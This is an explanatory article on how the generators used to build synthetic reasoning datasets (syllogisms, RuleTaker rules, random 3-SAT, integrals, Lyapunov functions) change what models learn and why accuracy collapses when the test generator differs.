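# Constructed and randomly sampled training data in reasoning tasks, and why models fail to transfer between them

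## What it means to draw the same problems in different ways

Researchers who train or test models on reasoning usually write a program to make the problems. The program generates hundreds of thousands of logic puzzles, equations or sets of rules, and a solver supplies the correct answer to each. Two such programs can follow the same rules but produce very different collections of problems. A model trained on one collection may correctly answer nearly every new problem from the same program but do little better than a coin flip on problems from the other.

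Logic suits this kind of study because the answers don't depend on human judgment. In many language datasets, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether someone cycling on the sand beside the ocean is on a beach. These labels rest on common sense, and people dispute some of them. Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) point out in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* that in a formally defined fragment of language, the answer is a mathematical fact. A program can therefore write the problems, and an automated theorem prover can solve them.

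### A small problem space

The simplest fragment of English that Schlegel and colleagues describe goes back to Aristotle. It has four sentence forms: "Every p is a q", "No p is a q", "Some p is a q" and "Some p is not a q", where p and q stand for nouns. Take these three sentences:

> Every artist is a beekeeper. Every beekeeper is a carpenter. Some artist is not a carpenter.

The sentences cannot all be true. The artist in the last one would have to be a beekeeper, and therefore a carpenter, which contradicts that sentence. Logicians call a set of statements *satisfiable* if some possible situation makes all of them true, so this set is unsatisfiable. Changing the first sentence to "Every beekeeper is an artist" makes the set satisfiable, because an artist who keeps no bees need not be a carpenter.

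"Every artist is a beekeeper" and "No artist is a beekeeper" are both true in a world without artists, though they look contradictory. In this fragment, a contradiction always needs at least one "Some" sentence, which asserts that somebody exists. Deciding satisfiability also decides validity, because an argument is valid exactly when its premises and the denial of its conclusion are together unsatisfiable.

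With three nouns (artist, beekeeper, carpenter), the four forms and six ordered pairs of different nouns give 24 sentences. There are 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 lists of three sentences, allowing repeats. Together these lists make up a *problem space*, the full set of instances that a task allows, each with one correct answer fixed by the task's rules. A *generator* is a program that draws instances from the problem space, each with some probability.

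One generator might use *random sampling*, picking each sentence from the 24 with equal probability and only then using a theorem prover to check whether the list is satisfiable. The contradiction above, two "Every" sentences in a chain and a "Some ... not" sentence that contradicts the chain, appears in 36 of the 13,824 lists, counting every choice of nouns and every order. The random generator therefore produces it on average once in 384 problems.

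Another generator might start with this contradiction, then choose the nouns and shuffle the sentences. The result is a *constructed instance*, a problem built around a chosen answer, pattern or difficulty. In longer problems, the program adds other sentences around the pattern and checks that they have not introduced an easier contradiction. If this generator builds half of its problems this way and draws the other half at random, the chain appears in slightly more than half of its output.

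Either program can produce any of the 13,824 lists, so both have *coverage*, meaning that every relevant pattern has some chance of appearing, however small. They differ in *probability mass*, the share of a generator's output made up of a given kind of problem.

### The answers stay fixed while the frequencies change

Switching generators changes how often each list appears, but not the correct answer to any of them. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs while the labelling function, which connects an input to its label, stays the same. The chapter's example is a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons.

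In most applications covariate shift is an assumption, and Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, cautions that it may fail for some tasks. For generated logic problems it holds by design, provided that the sentences mean the same thing under both generators. (A puzzle in which every unstated fact counts as false is a different task from one that leaves such facts open.) The correct function is then the same under every distribution, so a model that had learned it exactly would lose no accuracy when the generator changed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, therefore argue that a model whose accuracy collapses under a new distribution has not learned that function. The collapse does not show how close the model came or what it learned instead.

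The models in these studies are *transformers*, neural networks that split text into small units, represent each unit as a list of numbers, and pass the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every unit's numbers using information from other units. Schlegel and colleagues started with transformers already trained extensively on ordinary text and trained them further on labelled problems, 60,000 in a standard training set. Each problem is written in plain English, with a marker at the start of the text. From the marker's numbers after the last layer, the network computes one score for satisfiable and one for unsatisfiable, and the higher score determines its answer. The training procedure computes a penalty, the *loss*, which grows as the correct answer's score falls relative to the other. It then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over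 many examples. This further training uses only problems and their labels, without laws of logic or proofs.

Training reduces the average loss over the examples. A kind of problem that makes up 1% of the examples supplies 1% of the terms in that average, and a kind with a one-in-a-billion chance of being drawn will probably never appear in the data. So a sampler can cover every kind of problem, in that each has some chance of being drawn, and still give the model little or no training on some of them.

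Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in SimpleLogic, their problem space of short English puzzles. Each puzzle lists some facts and if-then rules and asks whether one further statement follows. It may use between 5 and 30 predicates (adjectives such as "happy") and up to four rules per predicate. The obvious generator gives every possible puzzle the same probability, and over 99.99% of its output has exactly 30 predicates and 120 rules, because there are vastly more ways to fill in a large puzzle than a small one. In a dataset of 560,000 puzzles, the number used in their experiments, fewer than 56 on average would be smaller. They call this a coverage problem, although the generator can produce puzzles of every size and the smaller ones are just very rare.

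### How much error can grow

A short calculation shows how far good performance on one generator carries over to another. Let P(x) be the probability that the training generator produces problem x, and Q(x) the probability that the test generator does. Let f(x) be the correct answer and h(x) the model's. The test error is the total probability, under Q, of the problems that the model gets wrong:

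$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)=\sum_{x:\,h(x)\neq f(x)}Q(x)=\sum_{x:\,h(x)\neq f(x)}\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x)\;\le\;\max_x\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\cdot \mathrm{err}_P(h)$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by P(x). The last step replaces every ratio with the largest one, and the remaining sum is the training error, meaning the error on fresh problems from the training generator. Test error is therefore at most training error times the largest ratio of test probability to training probability. Ben-David gives the bound in this form for classification, and Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) derive the version for squared error in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*. The derivation assumes covariate shift, since the same f appears on both sides, and coverage, since the division fails wherever P(x) is zero and Q(x) is not.

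Suppose that problems with long chains of "Every" sentences make up 1% of the training generator's output and 50% of the test generator's. A model answers every long-chain problem wrongly and every other problem correctly. Its *in-distribution accuracy*, the accuracy on unseen problems from the training generator, is 99%, but its accuracy on the test generator is 50%. If the relative frequencies of individual long-chain problems are the same in both generators, the largest ratio of a problem's test probability to its training probability is 50. The model's test error is therefore at its upper limit, which is 50 times its 1% training error. With two possible answers, random guessing would also average 50%, so the test score alone doesn't show that the model is always right on one kind of problem and always wrong on the other. If it had guessed on the long chains, it would have averaged 99.5%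 on the training generator and 75% on the test generator.

The bound changes when the training and test generators are swapped. If the model trains on the generator with 50% long chains and is tested on the one with 1%, the largest ratio is 99/50, or 1.98, so an error of 1% can grow to at most 1.98%. Good transfer in one direction is therefore not evidence of good transfer in the other.

Raising the in-distribution score is also a hard way to guarantee accuracy on the test generator. With a ratio of 50, guaranteeing 99% accuracy there requires an error of at most 0.02% on the training generator. Schlegel and colleagues evaluated on sets of 8,000 problems, where 0.02% is fewer than two mistakes. An evaluation of ordinary size can hardly distinguish a model that meets this requirement from one whose error rate is several times too high.

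Real ratios can be far larger than 50, because they multiply across the parts of a problem. In the random generator of Schlegel and colleagues, a sentence is universal ("Every" or "No") with probability 0.8 and a "Some" sentence with probability 0.2. If another generator lowered 0.8 to 0.4 and changed nothing else, each "Some" sentence would be three times as likely, and a problem made of twenty of them would be about 3.5 billion times as likely. With a ratio that large, the bound on the error is above 100% and so guarantees nothing.

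A model may still transfer well when the guarantee is useless. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for some simple functions, low-degree polynomials over continuous inputs, low error on the training distribution can carry over to the test distribution even when the training distribution gives no probability to parts of it. They also fitted a polynomial and a neural network to the same wave-shaped function on a small rectangle. Outside the rectangle, the polynomial continued to follow the wave over a sizeable area, while the network failed completely. Performance where training data are thin depends on which function the model learns, and the only way to find out how a transformer trained on logic problems will perform there is to test it on problems from another generator.

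### The RuleTaker claim

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) reported that transformers could learn to reason with rules stated in English. A typical problem from its system, RuleTaker, gives the facts that Bob is big and round and the rules that big people are rough and rough people are green, then asks whether Bob is green. The generator writes up to 16 facts and 9 rules at random and derives everything that follows from them. It discards the result if no derivation is deep enough. Otherwise, it selects equal numbers of questions with true and false answers.

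Clark and colleagues trained a transformer on questions of up to five inference steps, and it answered 99.2% of new ones correctly. Another, trained on questions of at most three steps, scored 97.6% on questions that needed five. The models also did well on most of the hand-written rule sets they were tested on. Clark and colleagues concluded that transformers can reliably emulate the input and output of a formal reasoner, but left open whether this amounts to reasoning. This is still a strong claim, because a reliable emulation should stay accurate when the problems are generated in a different way.

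In Clark and colleagues' own experiments, a model trained only on questions answerable by looking up a stated fact scored 100% on that kind of question but 11.2% on five-step questions. It had learned to call everything false unless the text stated it outright. This failure is unsurprising, because its training data included none of the harder questions. A more revealing failure occurred on a hand-written set of twelve rules about electrical circuits, where the model trained on questions with the most inference steps scored 76.7%, while a model that had seen at most one step scored 97.5%. Clark and colleagues traced almost all the failures of the models trained on more steps to one type of question, which their generator produced very rarely, and suggested that this rarity was the cause. They called such gaps blind spots.

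In another check, they deleted from each problem a sentence that the proof needed, which changed the correct answer from true to false. This amounts to a small change in how the problems are generated. Accuracy on these problems was 81%, whereas a theorem prover would have made no mistakes.

Richardson and Sabharwal (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, ran a standard solver on the RuleTaker problems and found that the median problem required no trial assignments and no backtracking. They then used a different generator to build harder problems in the RuleTaker style. Two models that scored 97.5% and 98.7% on the usual test scored 57.7% and 59.6% on the new one, where always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. Because the new problems were both harder and drawn differently, the results don't show how much each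 change contributed to the drop.

Zhang and colleagues compared two generators that drew from the same problem space and found that a model with near-perfect accuracy on problems from either one failed on many problems from the other. Schlegel and colleagues trained a transformer on constructed syllogism problems that contained every pattern of contradiction possible in the fragment. It scored 96% on constructed problems but 54% on random ones.

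## Sampling problems at random and selecting the hard ones

A random problem generator takes little code, but choosing its probabilities is harder because they determine how many of the problems need any search. Computer scientists encountered this difficulty while testing solvers for *Boolean satisfiability* (SAT), and researchers have since used their remedy to make training data for neural networks.

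### Random k-SAT

A SAT formula consists of variables, each true or false, and *clauses*, which join variables or their negations with "or". The clause "a or not b or c" fails only when a is false, b is true and c is false. A *satisfying assignment* gives the variables truth values that make every clause true. In k-SAT, every clause has exactly k variables. 2-SAT is solvable in linear time, but 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving every 3-SAT formula would also yield fast methods for many other search problems.

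Cook and Mitchell (1997), in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*, survey the standard generator. For 3-SAT it works like this:

1. Fix the number of variables, n, and the number of clauses, m.
2. For each clause, pick three different variables at random.
3. Negate each of the three with probability 1/2.
4. Once all m clauses are in place, run a solver to find out whether the formula is satisfiable.

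With 50 variables there are 156,800 possible clauses, all equally likely. How the output looks then depends mostly on the ratio m/n. A given assignment makes a random clause fail with probability 1/8, since all three parts must come out false. The average number of satisfying assignments per formula is therefore

$$E = 2^n\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m$$

For 50 variables, this average is about 2.25 million with 150 clauses, 380 with 215 clauses and 0.0045 with 300. The probability that a formula is satisfiable cannot exceed the average, so fewer than one in 200 of the 300-clause formulas are satisfiable. The average falls to 1 at a ratio of 5.19, but satisfiable formulas become scarce at ratios well below that. With 215 clauses, roughly half of the formulas are unsatisfiable, but the average is still high because some of the others have very many satisfying assignments. For large n, the change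 from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable occurs at a ratio of about 4.27, according to experiments. The change becomes more abrupt as n grows, and researchers call it a *phase transition*.

Solver effort peaks in the same place. DPLL, the procedure behind most complete solvers, gives one variable a value, works out which other values this forces, and backs up when it reaches a *conflict*, meaning that some clause can no longer hold. At ratios below 3, almost any early choice leads to a solution. Above 6, a few choices usually produce a conflict, so the solver can rule out large groups of assignments with little work. In between, solutions are scarce and conflicts appear late, so the solver has to follow many long branches before backing up. Cook and Mitchell cite measurements in which the work doubled with about every 20 extra variables near the transition, but only with every 68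 at higher ratios.

Many earlier experiments had missed this region. One popular generator put each variable or its negation into a clause with a fixed probability, so clause lengths varied. A 1979 analysis proved that DPLL solves such formulas quickly on average, which seemed to show that DPLL was efficient. Franco and Paull later showed that a fixed number of random guesses would almost always satisfy them too. Cook and Mitchell note that most published experiments had used ratios in the easy region, where solvers sometimes handled thousands of variables with two or three backtracks. *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) showed that random formulas can be hard if the distribution and its parameters are chosen appropriately.

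### Turning hard formulas into English

Richardson and Sabharwal used the phase transition to make reasoning problems in English. Their generator picks a number of clauses that puts the ratio of clauses to variables inside a chosen range. For each clause, it draws two or three variables, negates some, and selects an English template with that many slots. For example, the clause "not carrot or steak or apples" becomes "If carrot and not steak then apples". The model has to decide whether any set of ingredients obeys all the rules.

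They made 187,000 of these recipe problems, with 5 to 12 variables each. Another 219,000 problems combined rules such as "Every doctor who is not a philosopher is a baker" with statements about named people. Each rule applies to every named person separately, so rules over five to eight nouns expand into 16 to 70 variables. In both sets, most formulas came from ratios at which 40% to 60% of random formulas are satisfiable.

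To test whether this choice matters, they trained T5, a transformer with about 770 million parameters, on 10-variable recipe problems sampled in three ways. They then tested it on problems with 5 to 10 variables:

| Source of training problems | Accuracy on easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Both extremes of the ratio | 88.4% | 77.1% |
| A wide range of ratios | 89.7% | 78.7% |
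| The critical region | 92.4% | 86.4% |

Training on problems from the critical region added about eight points on hard problems. It also helped on easy problems, even though these came from the extremes that the training data largely left out. Training on problems sampled from a wide range was barely better than training only on easy ones.

The experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from harder problems, from the loss of length as a cue, or from both. Most formulas in a wide range are easy. In addition, when the number of variables is fixed, short lists of rules are mostly satisfiable and long lists mostly unsatisfiable, so a model can often get the answer by judging length. Near the critical ratio, length is almost useless for predicting the answer.

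Trained on the full sets, T5 averaged 93.4% on new recipe problems and 94.7% on new problems about people. Larger problems were another matter. The next table gives accuracy on hard recipe problems, by the number of variables in training and in testing:

| Variables in training | 5 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.9% | 67.4% | 60.3% | 53.5% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 94.0% | 74.8% | 67.5% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
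| 10 | 89.7% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 60.1% | 50.0% |
| 12 | 91.1% | 81.0% | 70.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 to 12 | 98.1% | 88.5% | 80.7% | 72.7% | 51.8% |

The model trained on mixed sizes did best on every test, but it also had more training data than the others, so the mixture may not fully explain its lead. All five models scored at or near chance on problems with 50 variables. A problem of that size near the critical ratio has more than 200 sentences, and length alone may explain some of the failure.

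Richardson and Sabharwal also used the method to build the harder RuleTaker problems on which two well-trained models scored below 60%. RuleTaker needs plain facts as well as rules, so they let the generator draw the same variable more than once in a clause. "Red or red or red" then becomes the fact "The lion is red", and a clause with one repeat becomes a rule with a single condition. These problems had only five to seven variables.

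### Deciding which problems to keep

Each way of building a dataset changes more than its difficulty. Uniform sampling is the easiest to describe and reproduce, and it lets the builder calculate how often a given pattern will appear, but most of the samples may be of one kind. Nearly all uniform samples from SimpleLogic are of the largest size, contradictions in random syllogism data tend to have short proofs, and random graphs seldom require a deep search.

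Spreading the sizes evenly corrects the imbalances that the builder knows about. Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, do this by discarding some of the common problems. Let P(x) be the share of the original generator's output in which a chosen feature, such as length, has the value x. The procedure keeps a problem with value x with probability

$$g(x)=\frac{\min_{x'}P(x')+\varepsilon}{P(x)+\varepsilon}$$

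Suppose that 90% of problems are short, 9% medium and 1% long. With ε = 0, the procedure keeps every long problem, one in nine of the medium ones and one in ninety of the short ones, so the three lengths become equally common. It must draw about 33 problems for each one it keeps. Setting ε to 0.025 reduces this to 14 draws, but then long problems make up only 14% of those kept.

Shin and colleagues tried sampling grids evenly across their features in Karel, a small language for steering a robot around a grid. The model is given grids from before and after a program runs and has to write the program. A model trained on the usual data scored 73.5% on the usual test, but 27.9% when the same programs were illustrated with new, evenly sampled grids. On one narrow test set, with many markers on most squares, it scored 0.04%. A model trained on evenly sampled grids scored 69.0% on that set but was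 slightly less accurate on the usual test.

However, the builder has to think of the right features in advance, and Shin and colleagues chose theirs by hand. Spreading a feature evenly can also create a cue. In random 3-SAT, an evenly spread clause ratio predicts the answer, as it did in Richardson and Sabharwal's wide-range sample.

Sampling at the critical ratio removes that cue and gives roughly equal numbers of both answers without further selection. It requires a task with a known transition, and the right ratio changes with problem size. In the smallest set of UBC's *Uniform Random-3-SAT*, a standard benchmark collection, each formula has 20 variables and 91 clauses, a ratio of 4.55. The resulting dataset is also narrow. At 12 variables, Richardson and Sabharwal's mixed-size model scored 88.5% on hard problems but 85.0% on easy ones, perhaps because it had seen so few easy ones. The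 ratio also doesn't guarantee that an individual formula will be hard or easy. Gent and Walsh (1996) found regions where problems are usually easy but sometimes extraordinarily hard.

When no critical ratio is known, dataset builders can generate far more problems than they need and filter them by solver effort or proof length. This controls the measured property directly, but most of the computing time goes into discarded problems. For example, UBC's *Controlled Backbone Size Instances* fix the size of a formula's *backbone*, the set of variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment. The generator produces a random formula and starts again if the formula is unsatisfiable or its backbone has the wrong size.

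A filter may also remove more formulas with one answer than with the other. A solver can stop at the first satisfying assignment it finds, but it must rule out every assignment before declaring a formula unsatisfiable. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, recorded a median of 1.5 conflicts on random satisfiable formulas with 36 variables and 16.5 on unsatisfiable ones, although the unsatisfiable formulas also had about twice the clause ratio. Requiring at least ten conflicts would remove half or more of the satisfiable formulas and at most half of the unsatisfiable ones. Filtering by the length of a proof of contradiction is even more lopsided, because satisfiable formulas have no such proof.

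Suppose a difficulty filter keeps 10% of the satisfiable problems and 40% of the unsatisfiable ones from an evenly split pool. The filtered set is 80% unsatisfiable, so a model can score 80% by always answering "unsatisfiable". Discarding the surplus unsatisfiable problems restores the balance, but the remaining satisfiable problems are the hardest 10% of the original satisfiable ones, while the unsatisfiable problems come from the hardest 40% of theirs. Any feature that correlates with solver effort may then help a model tell the two apart.

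The mix of satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems also affects how hard a test looks. On the hard puzzles in *SATBench* (2025), language models averaged 67.3% accuracy on satisfiable problems and 39.3% on unsatisfiable ones. At those rates, a model would score 53.3% on an evenly split test and 44.9% on one that is 80% unsatisfiable.

Time limits tend to remove hard problems rather than select them. The data pipeline in *SAT-RL* (2026) aims for equal numbers of problems with each answer, but it discards those on which the solver runs out of time, which are likely to be among the hardest.

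Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, match satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas more closely. They take an unsatisfiable formula and look for one small edit that makes it satisfiable: negating a variable in one clause, replacing it with another variable, or deleting a clause. The two formulas then have almost the same ratio of clauses to variables.

### Hard for a solver, hard for a network

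Even among solvers, how much effort a problem takes depends on the solver. Cook and Mitchell report that DPLL is hopelessly slow on many critical formulas with much more than 400 variables. WalkSAT, which starts from a random assignment and repairs it one variable at a time, solved about half of a set of formulas with 2,000 variables, taking roughly an hour on each. Since about half were satisfiable, it probably solved nearly all of those, though it can never prove that a formula has no solution.

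Neural networks differ from solvers in other ways. Richardson and Sabharwal found that their solver ran into a median of six conflicts on the problems about people and four on the recipe problems, yet T5 was slightly more accurate on the problems about people. They suggest that the model had learned to treat the named people alike, so that many variables added little difficulty.

Some evidence suggests that formulas near the critical ratio are hard for language models too. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, asked models for satisfying assignments to formulas with up to ten variables. Most models did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the critical region. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did far better. Zhang, Chen and Chen asked models to decide whether formulas with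 75 variables were satisfiable, and found a different pattern. Most of their models were almost always right at a ratio of 3.5 and almost always wrong from 5.0 upwards, where the formulas become easier for solvers again. These models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so their accuracy followed the share of formulas that were. GPT-5 and o1 were much more accurate at high ratios.

Verma separated solver effort from the clause ratio by turning graphs into formulas. Each formula requires the number of active links at every point of a graph to be odd or even, in a combination that no choice of links can satisfy. Proofs of the contradiction grow exponentially with the size of the graph if it is densely interconnected, but far more slowly if it is shaped like a ladder. The two kinds of formula have nearly equal clause ratios. With 60 variables, a solver ran into 51 times as many conflicts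 on average on the interconnected graphs as on the ladders. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 were 20 and 17 points more accurate on the ladders, as solver effort would predict, but Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate. Verma had to test the models on smaller formulas, with 12 to 30 variables. Up to 24 variables, the solver's conflicts differed less than fourfold between the two kinds of graph, so this is a weaker test than the figure of 51 suggests.

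Verma avoided that problem with a simpler experiment, which took five unsatisfiable formulas, each encoding the claim that every pigeon has its own hole when there is one more pigeon than holes, then renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses. This doesn't change the length of the shortest proof, but Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7%. Llama 4 got nearly all of the formulas wrong both before and after the changes.

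## Generating problems from their solutions

A typical SAT generator draws a formula and then runs a solver to label it. This approach is impractical when solving is slow, and it fails when nobody knows a general method. But many such problems are easy to generate by starting from a solution.

For example, finding a polynomial's roots, the values at which it equals zero, takes work, but building a polynomial from chosen roots takes only multiplication. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, illustrate this with the roots 3, 5 and 7:

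$$P(X)=2(X^2+1)(X-3)(X-5)(X-7)$$

In this form, a model can simply copy the roots from the brackets. Multiplying everything out gives the same polynomial without that clue:

$$P(X)=2X^5-30X^4+144X^3-240X^2+142X-210$$

Each root still divides the constant term, 210, but using that fact is part of solving the problem.

*Backward generation* samples a solution and then derives a problem that has it. *Forward generation* samples a problem and then computes its solution with a solver. Alfarano and colleagues used both methods to make systems of equations paired with proofs of their stability. Backward generation took about 0.8 seconds of processor time per system, while forward generation took nearly three minutes, even though its systems were smaller.

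The drawback is that a problem's probability now depends on how likely the generator is to draw its solution. Problems with long or unusual solutions may hardly ever appear, even if the problems themselves are short and ordinary.

### Three generators for integrals

*Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) measured the effect of this drawback on symbolic integration. An integral of a function f is a function whose derivative is f. Differentiation follows a few fixed rules and always succeeds, but integration may require a long search. Some functions, such as exp(x²), have integrals that can't be written in terms of the usual functions.

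Lample and Charton built random expressions from x, small whole numbers, the four arithmetic operations and 15 functions such as sine and logarithm. They turned these into problems in three ways:

1. The forward generator draws a function and runs SymPy, a computer algebra program, to integrate it. It discards functions that SymPy cannot integrate.
2. The backward generator draws a function and differentiates it. The derivative becomes the problem and the original function becomes the answer.
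3. The integration-by-parts generator draws two functions, F and G, with derivatives f and g, and applies the rule ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG. If the dataset already contains the integral of fG, the rule gives the integral of Fg without a solver.

All three produce correct pairs, but of very different lengths. The table gives average lengths in symbols:

| Generator | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 18.9 | 49.6 |
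| Backward | 70.2 | 21.3 |
| Integration by parts | 17.5 | 26.4 |

Differentiating a complicated function usually makes it longer, so backward problems are long and their answers short. A short problem with a long answer is rare in backward data. The integral of x³ sin(x), for instance, is −x³ cos(x) + 3x² sin(x) + 6x cos(x) − 6 sin(x). A generator that draws answers at random is very unlikely to draw this one, so the problem will probably never appear in the training data.

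Lample and Charton trained a transformer on each of four combinations of the data, with 20 million to 40 million examples from each generator. At test time, a procedure called *beam search* kept the 50 answers that the model rated most likely, and a program checked each of them. A problem counted as solved if any of the 50 was correct. The table gives these scores, with the score for a single answer in brackets:

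| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% (93.6%) | 17.2% (10.9%) | 88.9% (85.6%) |
| Backward | 27.5% (18.9%) | 99.7% (98.4%) | 59.2% (42.9%) |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% (41.6%) | 99.7% (98.2%) | 99.5% (96.8%) |
| All three | 94.3% (89.1%) | 99.7% (98.1%) | 99.7% (97.2%) |

On the backward test, the model trained on forward data scored 82.5 points below the one trained on backward data. Lample and Charton attribute such losses to differences in expression length. A model trained on backward data learns that integration shortens expressions, which is wrong for forward problems, and a model trained on forward data learns that it lengthens them. The by-parts results fit this explanation, because by-parts problems are about as short as forward ones and the forward model handles them well. But the datasets also differ in which functions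 they include. Forward data contain only functions that SymPy can integrate, and SymPy solves just 30% of the backward test.

Lample and Charton conclude that what looks like a failure to generalise is "in fact a consequence of data generation". The last row of the table supports them, since the same network did well on all three tests after training on all three kinds of data, so it evidently had the capacity. However, the rules of integration are the same in every dataset, and a model that had learned them from backward data would not have failed on simple functions like x⁵ sin(x), as this one did. Training instead led the model to use a shortcut that the generator had made available.

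Mixing also helped less with problems from a generator outside the mixture. The model trained on backward and by-parts data solved nearly all problems of those two types, but only 56.1% of forward problems.

The choice of test generator matters just as much when comparing a model with other software. On 500 backward problems, Lample and Charton's model, which had trained on 40 million problems from the same generator, solved 99.6%. The commercial program Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. The model trained on forward data would have scored far below Mathematica on these problems.

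Even so, that model learned to do more than imitate its solver. It integrated some functions that SymPy could not, such as x²(tan²(x) + 1) + 2x tan(x) + 1, whose integral is x² tan(x) + x.

### Building stable systems from their proofs

Alfarano and colleagues applied backward generation to the problem of finding *Lyapunov functions*, which prove that a system of equations is stable. The equations describe how several quantities change over time. Such a system is stable around a resting point if it stays close to that point whenever it starts close enough. In 1892 the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that a system is stable if it has a function that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system evolves. Solvers can find these functions for some small polynomial systems, but no method works in general.

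Working backward, the generator starts with the function and constructs a system for it:

1. Draw a random function V that has its minimum only at the resting point.
2. Compute its gradient, ∇V, which points in the direction in which V increases fastest.
3. Take −∇V and multiply each coordinate by the square of a random function. Movement in the resulting direction can never increase V, because squares are never negative.
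4. Add random multiples of vectors perpendicular to ∇V. Movement along these leaves V unchanged.
5. Expand and simplify the equations.

Take V = x² + y², whose gradient is (2x, 2y). Multiply the first coordinate of −∇V by y², leave the second alone, and add x times the perpendicular vector (2y, −2x). The result is

$$\dot{x}=-2xy^2+2xy,\qquad \dot{y}=-2y-2x^2$$

where the dots denote rates of change. V then changes at the rate −4x²y² − 4y², which is never positive, although the equations give little hint of V.

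Several details of the procedure hide V in the equations. Without the random factors and perpendicular vectors, the system would be −∇V, and the model could recover V by ordinary integration. Perpendicular vectors of length one would leave the factor 1/‖∇V‖ in the equations, from which a model could work out the gradient. Alfarano and colleagues instead make these vectors by swapping two coordinates of the gradient and changing one sign, as in the example, so that traces of the gradient tend to disappear when the equations are expanded. They also limit the degree and coefficients of the functions squared in step 3, because otherwise the terms with the highest powers would show which part of the system came from that step.

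They also derived up to five systems from each function. A model trained on one system per function solved 58% of a forward-generated test, compared with 73% for up to five systems per function and 68% for up to 100. The training set stayed at a million systems, so a higher limit meant fewer different functions. Seeing several systems with the same answer may help a model work out which parts of the equations matter.

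On new systems from the backward generator, the model found a valid Lyapunov function 99% of the time with a single answer. With 50 answers, it found one for 73% of random polynomial systems that a solver had already solved. Alfarano and colleagues argue that a model that had only learned to reverse the generator would have scored close to zero on these systems. A model trained on forward systems like these scored 88%, 15 points higher than the backward-trained model, a far smaller gap than in integration.

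The loss was larger on systems paired with *barrier functions*, which may be zero away from the resting point as well. The backward model solved 35% of these, compared with 98% for a model trained on them. Adding a few solved barrier problems to the million backward systems removed most of the difference:

| Barrier examples added | Forward test, Lyapunov | Forward test, barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 35% |
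| 30 | 75% | 61% |
| 300 | 83% | 89% |
| 3,000 | 85% | 93% |
| 30,000 | 89% | 95% |

On another test, with 1,500 systems that the standard solver SOSTOOLS could solve, adding 300 barrier examples, only 0.03% of the training data, raised accuracy from 54% to 84%. Perhaps the backward model already had most of the skills it needed and only had to learn what kind of answer the new problems allow. The type of example also mattered. Adding 10,000 forward systems with Lyapunov functions raised the Lyapunov score to 86% but the barrier score only to 38%.

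The added examples also helped on random polynomial systems that no solver had selected. Making barrier problems 0.1% of the training data raised the share of two- and three-equation systems that a smaller version of the model solved from 2.3% to 9.2%. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because many random systems are unstable and have no Lyapunov function.

Transfer in the opposite direction was poor. The models trained on forward data solved 15% and 10% of the backward test. Alfarano and colleagues suggest that the forward training sets, with 300,000 and 100,000 systems, were too small. The systems in them also had at most three equations, while half of the backward systems had four or five. This difference can't fully explain the poor transfer, because even if all the successes were on the smaller systems, the better model solved no more than about 30% of those.

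In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) tested Alfarano and colleagues' transformer on 109 systems from published control engineering work. It solved 38% of them, compared with 62% for SOSTOOLS and 84% for their own method. When they kept the terms in the transformer's answers but recalculated the coefficients, the number solved rose from 41 to 59, so in at least 18 of its 68 failures the terms were usable and only the coefficients were wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, because it was trained only on functions that work everywhere, while Fu and colleagues accept functions that work within a stated region, and some of the published systems are stable only near the resting point.

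### Choosing which solutions to sample

A backward generator can also draw its solutions from a distribution that resembles the intended problems. *FISolver* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for *first integrals*, quantities that stay constant while a system evolves. For the frictionless spring ẋ = y, ẏ = −x, one such quantity is x² + y², which is proportional to the spring's energy.

Zhong and colleagues' basic generator sampled expressions with up to six operations and derived a system that keeps each one constant. A model trained on these systems performed poorly on a family of equations solved by a specialised program, perhaps because the program's answers often contain dozens of operations. They then trained a language model on about 2,000 of those answers to write similar expressions, and derived a system from each new expression. The expressions don't need checking, because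 the derivation ensures that they stay constant.

A model trained on 340,000 of these pairs solved 28.4% of the program's problems. When the program's own problems made up 2% of the training data (7,000 examples), accuracy rose to 35.4%. For Lyapunov functions, only 300 barrier examples produced a much larger gain. The program's own examples may have helped less here because the synthetic answers already imitated the program's answers.

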